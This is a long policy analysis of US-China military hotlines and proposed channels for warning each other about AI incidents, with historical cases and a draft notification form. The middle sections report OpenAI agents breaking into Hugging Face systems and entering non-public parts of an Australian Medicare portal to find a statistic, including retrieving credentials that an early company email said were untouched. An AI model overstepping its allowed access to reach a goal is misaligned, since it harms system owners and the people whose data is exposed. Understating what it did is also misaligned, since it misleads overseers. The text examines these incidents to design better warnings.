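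The Defense Telephone Link connects the Pentagon with the Chinese defence ministry. The two sides had discussed it for years before President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. They announced a formal agreement on 29 February 2008. Neither the first test call nor the first operational call involved a dispute between them. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the test call that April and congratulated his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, on a promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008). The first operational call followed the 12 May earthquake in Sichuan, according to Garamone, a reporter for the Pentagon's press service.

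The Defense Telephone Link carries speech, so an official who refuses a call learns almost nothing of what the caller wanted to say. The original line between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, and its messages arrived whether or not the leader at the other end wanted to talk. In practice, the American and Chinese staffs arrange calls between senior officers in advance, so the receiving side can decline or delay.

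### What happened when Washington called

On the morning of 1 April 2001, Chinese time, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base on the island.

An American diplomat in Washington recalled in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that nobody there knew the crew's condition in the first hours after the collision. By noon in Beijing, CNN was leading its news with the story. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, briefed reporters about 18 hours after the collision, and Scoop's *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident* (2001) reproduces his statement. *U.S. Diplomatic Team Seeks Contact With Navy Plane Crew* (2001) quotes his spokesman as saying that day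 that the crew was "still out of touch with us". Two attachés and a consul had gone to Hainan to look for them.

Tate (2001), in *U-S Plane China (L)*, reported from the White House that the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, did meet a Chinese vice foreign minister on 1 April, but the minister could not or would not give Washington access to the crew. American officials first saw the crew on about 3 April, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the meeting should have come earlier, according to PBS (2001). The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* recounts that senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts on 5 April. The crew's release depended on a letter of 11 April, in which Prueher (2001) proposed a meeting a week later on the causes of the collision and acknowledged that China would use it to raise American reconnaissance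 flights.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, did reach General Li Zuocheng, the chief of China's Joint Staff Department, on 30 October 2020. American intelligence had suggested that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election, and Milley told Li that no attack was coming. He allegedly added that he would call Li ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl counts this as a reported use of the Defense Telephone Link and as one of the few publicly known cases in which a hotline seems to have calmed a crisis.

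A promise to announce an attack is hard to believe, since a general who kept it would lose the advantage of surprise. It may have mattered more to Li that the two men already knew each other. There is no Chinese account of what he thought of the call.

The second Milley call deserves more attention than it gets, because this time the Chinese side asked for it. Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2021 that the Chinese had asked on 31 December 2020 for another conversation, and that his staff scheduled it for 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. The Chinese waited eight days to speak to Milley, about as long as Clinton had waited to speak to Jiang, but nobody took Milley's delay as a snub.

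In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded with military exercises around the island. On 5 August it also cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. Politico reported that Chinese officers had not returned several calls from the Pentagon that week. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a report in the South China Morning Post, adds that Beijing suspended the hotline, although the published list of cancellations mentioned only meetings. The presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after a gap of 20 months.

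A Chinese balloon drifted across North America in late January and early February 2023. On 3 February, Beijing expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Washington said it was spying, and an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but the Chinese defence ministry refused. Five days later, a ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for the two militaries to talk. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024, after Wei had left office. Diplomats resumed contact sooner. The American secretary of state and China's top foreign-policy official met in Munich two weeks after the balloon was shot down.

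Of these cases, the balloon is closest to the kind of AI accident that worries both governments. An uncrewed machine crossed a border, its owner said this was unintended, and the other government didn't believe the explanation. The call could have been useful to both, but it never took place.

### Does a safety line encourage risk?

Chinese officials may leave calls unanswered because they think a hotline encourages the United States to take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose an American reconnaissance flight near China brings Washington 5 units of benefit, and one flight in 50 causes a crisis that does the United States 300 units of harm. The expected harm per flight is 6 units, which exceeds the benefit, so the United States doesn't fly. If a reliable hotline reduced the harm from a crisis to 200 units, the expected harm per flight would fall to 4 and the United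 States would fly. China would then face a risk that it didn't face without the hotline.

Chinese officials have complained many times about the underlying issue, foreign military activity near China. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that foreign warships and aircraft could best prevent incidents by staying away from China's waters and airspace. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reports that, after a maritime meeting in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy issued a statement agreeing that communication helps to avoid miscalculation but opposing "close-in reconnaissance".

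These statements object to the flights but accept the communication. Chinese analysts who write about crisis management often favour more communication. Ruhl reports that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has held up the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a military commentator, as saying that the two militaries needed to refine their rules regularly because an unintended incident at sea could have wider consequences.

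Moral hazard fits the EP-3 case best, since China insisted on putting reconnaissance on the agenda of the follow-up meeting. It does little to explain the balloon, which was a Chinese craft over American territory, and it fits the second Milley call even worse, because China asked for that one. The argument also works only if the United States is close to giving up the flights. American aircraft flew such missions before 2001, when the lines were poor, and China was still complaining about them in 2026. If China left calls unanswered to make the flights too risky, it has not stopped them.

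### Does anyone near the phone have the authority to speak?

Another explanation is that the officials who could pick up the phone aren't allowed to say anything without permission. The PLA reports to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister mainly represents the military to foreigners and doesn't command forces. An officer would be taking a serious personal risk by confirming facts to the Americans before the leadership had settled on its version, but would be fairly safe letting the phone ring.

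This probably accounts for some of the delay in April 2001. The vice foreign minister who met Prueher belonged to a civilian ministry, while the army was holding the crew. The army also had reason to present its pilot's conduct favourably, so the leadership may have needed time to find out what had happened. The difference between Li Zuocheng and the vice foreign minister is also consistent with this explanation. Li was a member of the Central Military Commission, and in October 2020 his main task was to listen, which requires less authority than explaining an accident.

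But lack of authority should delay an answer only by hours or days, until the leadership has decided what to say. It can't explain a suspension that lasted until the following year. In February 2023, the ministry considered Austin's request for a call, turned it down and published its reason, so a duty officer's fear of speaking wasn't the cause there either.

### Silence as leverage

A government can also withhold contact to punish the other side or obtain something from it. China has done this repeatedly over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) records that the PLA suspended military dialogue in October 2008 because of American arms sales to the island. The Defense Telephone Link had then been operating for about six months. The following March, Chinese ships harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American ocean surveillance ship, in the kind of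 confrontation that the link might have helped to manage.

The United States has used the same tool. It suspended military contacts in 1989, after the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, and restored them in 1993, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2013), a later edition of the same research service's report.

Leverage explains the August 2022 cancellations very well, since Beijing announced them as a response to Pelosi's visit and ended them after the two presidents met. It is also the most natural explanation for the refusal in 2023, although anger would look much the same from outside, as it would in Jiang's case in 1999. It may also explain why American officials struggled to get regular access to the EP-3 crew while Beijing demanded an apology.

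Withholding contact works only when the other government wants it more. Ruhl notes that the Biden administration made crisis communication a priority partly because China had ignored the existing lines. That was a reasonable response, but it also showed Beijing that Washington valued the calls. China doesn't seem to have gained much by ignoring them, since American arms sales to Taiwan, for instance, continued.

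Leverage therefore accounts for the long silences better than the other two explanations, and lack of authority may account for the slow start in 2001, but a handful of publicly known cases can't settle the question. It is mildly encouraging for a hotline that China did talk in late 2020 and early 2021, when its commanders were frightened and wanted to know what the Americans intended. Beijing has mostly refused to talk when it was angry and had little to learn, and there is no known case of it refusing a call while it believed an American attack was imminent.

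### Can regular meetings build the habit?

Supporters of a new line, including Kelly and colleagues, usually reply that Washington and Beijing need more practice. Ruhl says the two countries will have to build a shared culture of using hotlines, as Washington and Moscow did after 1962. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the maritime agreement as a precedent for a standing dialogue on AI. They conclude that the two governments can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get practical benefits.

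The maritime meetings since 2024 offer some evidence for this. The two militaries have met twice a year since they resumed talks, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They kept to that schedule in 2024 although China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July, again over arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports. They also exchanged ideas on topics for 2027. Officers who have reviewed a year of near misses together should at least know who is responsible for what on the other side.

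The earlier history is much less encouraging. The agreement was meant to prevent accidents like the EP-3's collision with the fighter, which happened when it was three years old. In 2022, after 24 years of meetings, Beijing cancelled them within days of Pelosi's visit, while its forces were exercising around Taiwan and the risk of an accident had risen. Even if meeting had become a strong habit by then, a political order was enough to stop it.

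It is also hard to tell whether meetings produce good relations or the reverse. The Shanghai session overlapped with the summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the Chinese navy said the session was meant to carry out what the two leaders had agreed. Warm relations between the presidents could have caused both the meetings and the calm at sea. Scheduled meetings also exercise a different skill from emergency calls, and delegates who have prepared for months learn little about whether anyone will answer a call in the middle of the night. The hourly tests on the line to Moscow trained operators to answer such calls, and the maritime agreement has no equivalent.

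Godek and Elmgren would partly close this gap by connecting the two. They want the governments to adapt the maritime meetings and the Defense Telephone Link to incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone malfunctioning at sea, and to jointly review each one. The reviews seem especially useful because the officers concerned would have to discuss a false warning or a day-late answer face to face at the next meeting.

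### The military talks of 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military communication, starting with a video call between the two countries' top officers that December. The reopened hotline has seen limited use, according to UA.News. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up further military channels when they met in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025. Hegseth then went with Trump to Beijing in May 2026. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), he was the first Pentagon chief to accompany a president on such a trip since the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s.

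Commanders are talking again as well. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command oversees the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, at a conference in Canada around the start of September. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes this as the end of a two-year freeze at that level. The meeting matters because these two men would probably be the first to hear of a clash near Taiwan.

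The two militaries agreed in September to sign their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the two sides, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed extra channels and faster ways to communicate, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreement.

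The hold-up this time appears to be in Washington. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that China proposed the memorandum and is keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The Korea Times was still describing progress as slow in early December. China's enthusiasm is evidence against the idea that it thinks every crisis line encourages the United States to take risks. Beijing may want a text broad enough to restrict American patrols, and this could be why the agencies disagree, but neither government has published a draft.

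Another problem, according to experts cited by Kommersant, is that the working group sits at too low a level. A director and a senior colonel can't promise that a minister will follow the procedure they agree on. The experts also say the existing arrangements suit a collision at sea but not a major crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

### How outsiders could tell that a new line will be answered

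Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that one of the real questions about the AI channel is who sits at each end. Each government could answer this by naming an office, a duty officer for every shift and a deputy. The names needn't be public, but each government should give the other its list and update it when people change jobs.

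The duty officer should also have standing permission to acknowledge a message in writing, giving the time it arrived and the name of the official who will see it next. An acknowledgment doesn't commit the government to any version of events, so sending one requires very little authority. It would still have helped in 2001, when Washington spent the first day unsure whether anyone who could help had heard its questions. A written message can also reach a minister who has decided not to take calls.

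Regular tests would show whether the office is staffed. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which Washington and Moscow keep open around the clock. Arms treaties gave those centres a steady flow of routine notices, so their staff handled real messages on ordinary days. A US-China line without such traffic would need drills at irregular hours, including nights and national holidays. An office that missed one message in 20 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 60 random tests in a row. If the tests were weekly, an office would therefore have to pass every one for about 14 months to give reasonable confidence that it misses fewer than one message in 20.

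Even a perfect score on tests of the line would not show that calls would be answered during a dispute, because both governments would want to pass the tests. Leaders can order a fully staffed line to stop responding, as happened with the contacts of 2022. The governments could write into the AI arrangement that neither will suspend it over a dispute on another subject, but that would be a declaratory commitment, which either could break within hours. A log showing that acknowledgements kept arriving on time in the week after a large American arms sale to Taiwan would be better evidence.

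## Which AI incidents would warrant a warning, and what it would say

Officials at either end of the new incident channel will need a rule for when to use it. Bessent has come closest to offering one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports him saying that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover an American company's agent that escapes into a Chinese network. It wouldn't obviously cover a model from a third country, and it leaves "serious" undefined. The Straits Times reports that Stephen Wu, the investor who asked who would sit at each end, also wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count under the text.

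### Accidents, unintended actions and attacks

Most accidents during development, while a company is still training or testing a model, concern nobody abroad. If a model under test deletes files on its developer's own servers, a warning to Beijing would help no one and would give a rival information about an unreleased system. An official should tell the other government when the effects leave the developer's network or soon could, but a president doesn't need to. For instance, thieves who copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it wherever they have the hardware.

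A system already in use can also do something in another country that neither its developer nor its user intended. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials should exchange messages about such an incident within hours. The leaders should join in if the victim's government might retaliate before the officials have established the facts, which is why Sisson singles out nuclear command and control. Ruhl imagines an autonomous military craft that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Defence officials would probably make the first call, and the leaders would need to know quickly if the craft were heading for a warship.

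Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into a warning system. Criminals who attack with AI threaten both countries, so officials have a reason to share what they know, but a government that attacks the other won't send a warning. The victim's leader may still want the hotline, because only the other leader can order the attack to stop. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the American research institute the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), provisionally recommends keeping clearly hostile acts by a state out of the incident channel.

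In the first hours, an accident can look like an attack, and Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was an accident. If officials had to establish the cause before calling, they couldn't send a warning when it could help most. They can judge the possible consequences sooner than the cause, so it seems better to use the consequences to decide whether an official or a leader should make the call.

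### What earlier agreements used as a trigger

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Their Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because this included unexplained incidents, a government had to call even if it did not yet know what had gone wrong. The agreement also covered unidentified objects on missile-warning screens and signs of interference with the warning systems. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. Urgent messages were to go over the hotline.

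The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set a much lower threshold. The two navies had to exchange information about collisions, damage and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. They sent it through the naval attachés at each embassy and reviewed it at regular meetings. Reports of a minor collision therefore went to people who understood ships, and no president had to be involved. China and the United States based their maritime consultative meetings on a similar idea.

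Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl accident, in response to the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries promptly. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout that morning. The convention applies to any accident, whatever its cause, that releases or will probably release radioactive material and may carry it across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety.

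That is an attractive model for AI, but a software agent is harder to detect than radioactive fallout. The Swedes could measure the fallout that reached them and demand an explanation. Australia's government systems didn't detect the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A country that can't detect an intrusion depends entirely on the sender's honesty. The convention's wording also leaves each government to judge which releases matter, and an embarrassed government may decide that its own doesn't.

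The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers mostly handle events that take no judgement to identify, such as missile launches. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and the centres pass these notices on. Ruhl proposes that each government similarly announce major AI training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. He pointed out in 2024 that American companies already had to notify their own government under President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Notice of a training run would also reveal something about a competitor's plans, unlike notice of a missile test, which the other side would see anyway.

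In June 2013 President Barack Obama and President Vladimir Putin allowed officials to use the link between the centres to ask about cyber incidents that worried them. They also set up a telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Either government could make contact whenever it was concerned. According to American press reports, the Obama administration used the link between the centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. American agencies had publicly accused the Russian government more than three weeks earlier, so the message was a threat, much like Kosygin's over Syria, although the presidents had created the arrangement to clear up misunderstandings. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the message changed Russian behaviour.

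A leader-level rule for AI could borrow most from the 1971 agreement, which covered unexplained events and required a warning only when there was a risk of war. The 1972 agreement is a better guide for officials, who can handle many minor cases.

### What the proposals would count

Ruhl calls his proposal an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, after the 1971 text. It would cover both civilian and military systems, and the two countries could set up a new hotline for it or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. In one of his scenarios, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced system, which is accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China could call Washington even though neither country built the system. Bessent's wording would not cover that call, because it refers to each side's own models.

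The International Autonomous Incidents Agreement is narrower. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, suggested it to cover autonomous military systems, as a counterpart to the 1972 agreement. The Center for a New American Security later developed the idea in a study that the fund Ruhl manages paid for. Such an agreement suits drones and uncrewed ships, which have no crew to explain over the radio what they are doing, but it would probably do little about an AI agent that breaks into a website.

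IAPS has proposed the broadest arrangement, a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Godek and Elmgren describe four functions for it: agreeing on definitions and categories, routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, setting up notification procedures, and consulting after an incident to review it. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Starting with definitions makes sense because the two governments don't yet define "incident" the same way, but it is also risky because diplomats can spend years on definitions.

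Karson and Koh focus on notification. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, don't count. They propose separate tiers for how officials use the channel, based on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

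They want a dedicated channel partly because the existing ones are too slow and lack people who understand AI. They report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours' notice to set up. In one option they describe, the State Department would run the American end with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. This arrangement would bring in the technical knowledge that trade negotiators lack.

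Paul Triolo suggests a far lower threshold. He told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) doubt that the governments should negotiate thresholds. Triolo has also proposed that the governments define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation, but MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can hope for at present. They would have technical experts compare methods and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings when something extraordinary or urgent happens. The two countries could start doing this immediately, but each government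 would decide for itself what was extraordinary, and the official making that decision might have the strongest motive to conceal the incident.

### Two break-ins by date

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It had already told law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

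*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July, OpenAI staff identified an attack inside the company's own systems and started cancelling the affected credentials. The next day they asked Hugging Face to help cancel some more. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July. On 29 July it was still working with outside investigators to confirm what the models had done.

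The Medicare case moved much more slowly. In June OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's account. The model had trouble finding the figure and entered parts of a government statistics service that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time (18 June in the United States).

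OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, rated its impact as low, told Australia's signals intelligence agency at 5.26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Albanese announced the breach a few days later.

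| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | 19 June |
| Developer finds signs of trouble | 19 July | By 12 August |
| Developer knows whom its agents hit | 20 July | By 12 August |
| A government knows of the break-in | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| A government knows OpenAI's agents were responsible | By 21 July, from OpenAI's announcement at the latest | 11 September |
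| First chance for a warning between governments | 16 July as a question, 19 July as a partial warning | About 12 August |

The last row assumes that each company told its government at once and that the government passed the news on. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. On 16 July Beijing would have known that an AI agent had attacked an important platform, and Washington would have had nothing to report. The most useful message that day would have been a question from Beijing. American officials could have put it to every large developer, and OpenAI might have looked at its own network sooner. If the channel had been only for admitting responsibility, it would have gone unused for at least another three days. A warning from OpenAI could only have helped prevent a wrong guess about who was behind the attack, because Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

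Ninety-two days passed between the Medicare break-in and the call to the prime minister's office. Nobody noticed the break-in for the first 54 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to send its email, and the Australian government took another nine to tell its leader. A hotline between governments could have saved some of those nine days, but the 29-day delay depended on the company, and only better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days.

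The four sets of Australian websites that OpenAI later listed are also good test cases for a threshold. Only one of them, Medicare, is a clear case of unauthorised access. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get round access controls but failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. In Victoria they used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they saw should have been accessible. In New South Wales, the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool returned operational logs along with ordinary data.

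Triolo's trigger would have covered both Medicare and Hugging Face, and officials might have argued for days about whether it covered Victoria. Chan's would probably have covered neither Medicare nor Hugging Face, since nobody has reported serious physical or economic harm from them. Under the IAPS definition, Hugging Face is arguable and Medicare doesn't qualify, because a breach of a statistics portal that an agency can switch off hardly calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Yet Albanese raised the Medicare breach with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a matter of "extreme concern". A definition that excludes it seems too strict for warnings between officials, though about right for warnings between leaders.

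The governments could avoid the choice by using two thresholds. They would report any confirmed entry into a non-public system in the other country to an official within a day or so, and notify a leader only of an event that might provoke retaliation. This would fit the IAPS dialogue, whose routine exchanges would cover lesser incidents.

### A message short enough to send in time

Karson and Koh suggest that the two sides build a standard template from existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a framework for classifying harm from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These mostly help researchers catalogue incidents afterwards, and an emergency form should be much shorter. The 1986 convention is also useful because it lists what a government must send: the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility,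 the known or assumed cause, the likely spread and the protective measures. It also requires further reports as the situation develops.

The table adapts that list to AI. The example is an invented message from the American government to the Australian government, written as if on the day after OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and time | Duty officer, Washington, 13 August, 09:00 UTC. Please acknowledge |
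| What happened, and when | An AI model entered non-public parts of a government website on 18 June (UTC) |
| When the sender's side learned of it | The developer recorded it by 12 August |
| Whose system | An American company's experimental model, not released to the public |
| What it affected | Medicare statistics service: program files read, one small test file written |
| Whether it is still going on | No sign of continuing access |
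| Evidence the recipient can check | Times and internet addresses of the model's requests, attached |
| What the sender asks | Keep your server logs and tell us if they show anything else |
| What is still uncertain | Whether the model obtained passwords or other credentials |
| Next update | Within 24 hours, even if there is nothing new |

The attached times and addresses do the most to make such a message believable, because the Australians could check them against their own logs. If the logs showed intrusions from the same source that the message had left out, the Australians would have good reason to doubt the rest of it. A match would show that the sender had volunteered facts that an attacker would rather hide, though it wouldn't prove that nobody had intended the break-in.

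The two governments could agree on the Chinese and English versions of the form in advance, so translators would have only a few short entries to translate. They should also agree on who receives it. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### False alarms, blame and secrets

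An early warning will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI explained its month of silence over Medicare by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a respectable reason to wait a day or two. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, adds that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. Dave Orr of Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Neither company has yet had to keep to these standards with a government it distrusts.

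An official should send a warning when the expected harm from staying silent is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real emergency, *L* the harm from staying silent about a real one, and *c* the harm from a false alarm. A warning is worth sending when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*L* + *c*). Suppose *L* is 90 units. If a false alarm wastes an office's time and does 1 unit of harm, the official should write whenever the probability is above about 1 per cent. If it wakes a president and does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same evidence can justify a note to an official and not a call to a leader. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop reading the warnings.

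False reassurance may be the worse mistake. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's later *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as Gibson reproduces it, says the model did retrieve credentials from Services Australia. By then the agency had repeated the reassurance in a briefing for its minister. The investigators may have found more as they went on, which is normal. But a first message should separate what the sender has ruled out from what it has not yet found evidence of, and a correction should go to everyone who received the original.

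Governments and companies may also stay silent because a warning could look like an admission of guilt, and that fear is reasonable. After OpenAI's disclosure, Australia set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether the company had committed a crime. Karson and Koh try to reduce this fear by proposing a voluntary channel that would carry only factual and technical information, not arguments about blame. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. The governments could also add a sentence to the form stating that a warning admits no legal responsibility, although that wouldn't bind a prosecutor in either country.

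A voluntary channel is easier to agree on than a mandatory one, but governments can also more easily leave it unused. The 1986 convention at least legally requires states to report an accident that meets its definition. Without such a duty, warnings about AI incidents would depend on governments judging that silence would hurt them more than disclosure once the truth came out.

China also has to want the warnings. Karson and Koh acknowledge that American officials fear Beijing would ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel roughly equal danger, and they see signs of it. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a particular concern. This suggests that China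 is worried about accidents at home, but it is weaker evidence that China would tell Washington about one.

The last worry is that a warning would expose weaknesses. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests that the two sides start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A warning in the form above can mostly avoid revealing sensitive information, because the recipient needs to know what the system did to its own network but doesn't need to know the model's design or how it escaped its developer's controls. The recipient can also protect itself by acknowledging the message without revealing how much it had already noticed.

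It is harder to keep the sender's own intelligence agencies from blocking or delaying a warning. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally finds a way into a Chinese government database. A warning would lead China to fix the vulnerability, and American intelligence officers might prefer to leave it open. Chinese officials would face the same temptation if the roles were reversed. The field that records when the sender's side learned of the incident would help a little, since a gap of several weeks would lead the recipient to ask why the warning came so late. But an official could hide the gap by entering a false date, and the recipient would have difficulty proving that the date was false.

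## What makes an agreement trustless

A government that receives a warning about an AI incident has to decide whether to believe it. Agreeing to limit its own AI systems is riskier, because the government loses ground if the other side secretly ignores the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American institute RAND, gives this risk as the main reason rivals would need verification.

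### From coin tosses to treaties

The word "trustless" comes from cryptography, where it describes a procedure that people can rely on even if they don't believe each other. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), Manuel Blum asked how a divorced couple in different cities could toss a coin by phone to decide who got the car. In a modern version of his answer, Alice picks heads or tails, adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string and that nobody knows how to reverse. She reads the string to Bob, who then guesses heads or tails. Alice reveals her choice and the number, and Bob puts them through the same function to check that he gets the same string. Alice can't change her choice after hearing Bob's guess, and Bob can't work out her choice before he guesses.

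The word "trustless" spread with digital currencies. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, an author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed a system for electronic payments "without relying on trust". Thousands of computers, rather than a bank, each keep a copy of every past payment and reject any attempt to spend the same coin twice.

The computers reject an invalid payment, so the cheat never benefits, but a treaty can't stop a government that has decided to build a missile or a data centre. The other side can only detect the violation and respond. It can rely on the agreement without trusting its rival only if it can do both before the violator benefits.

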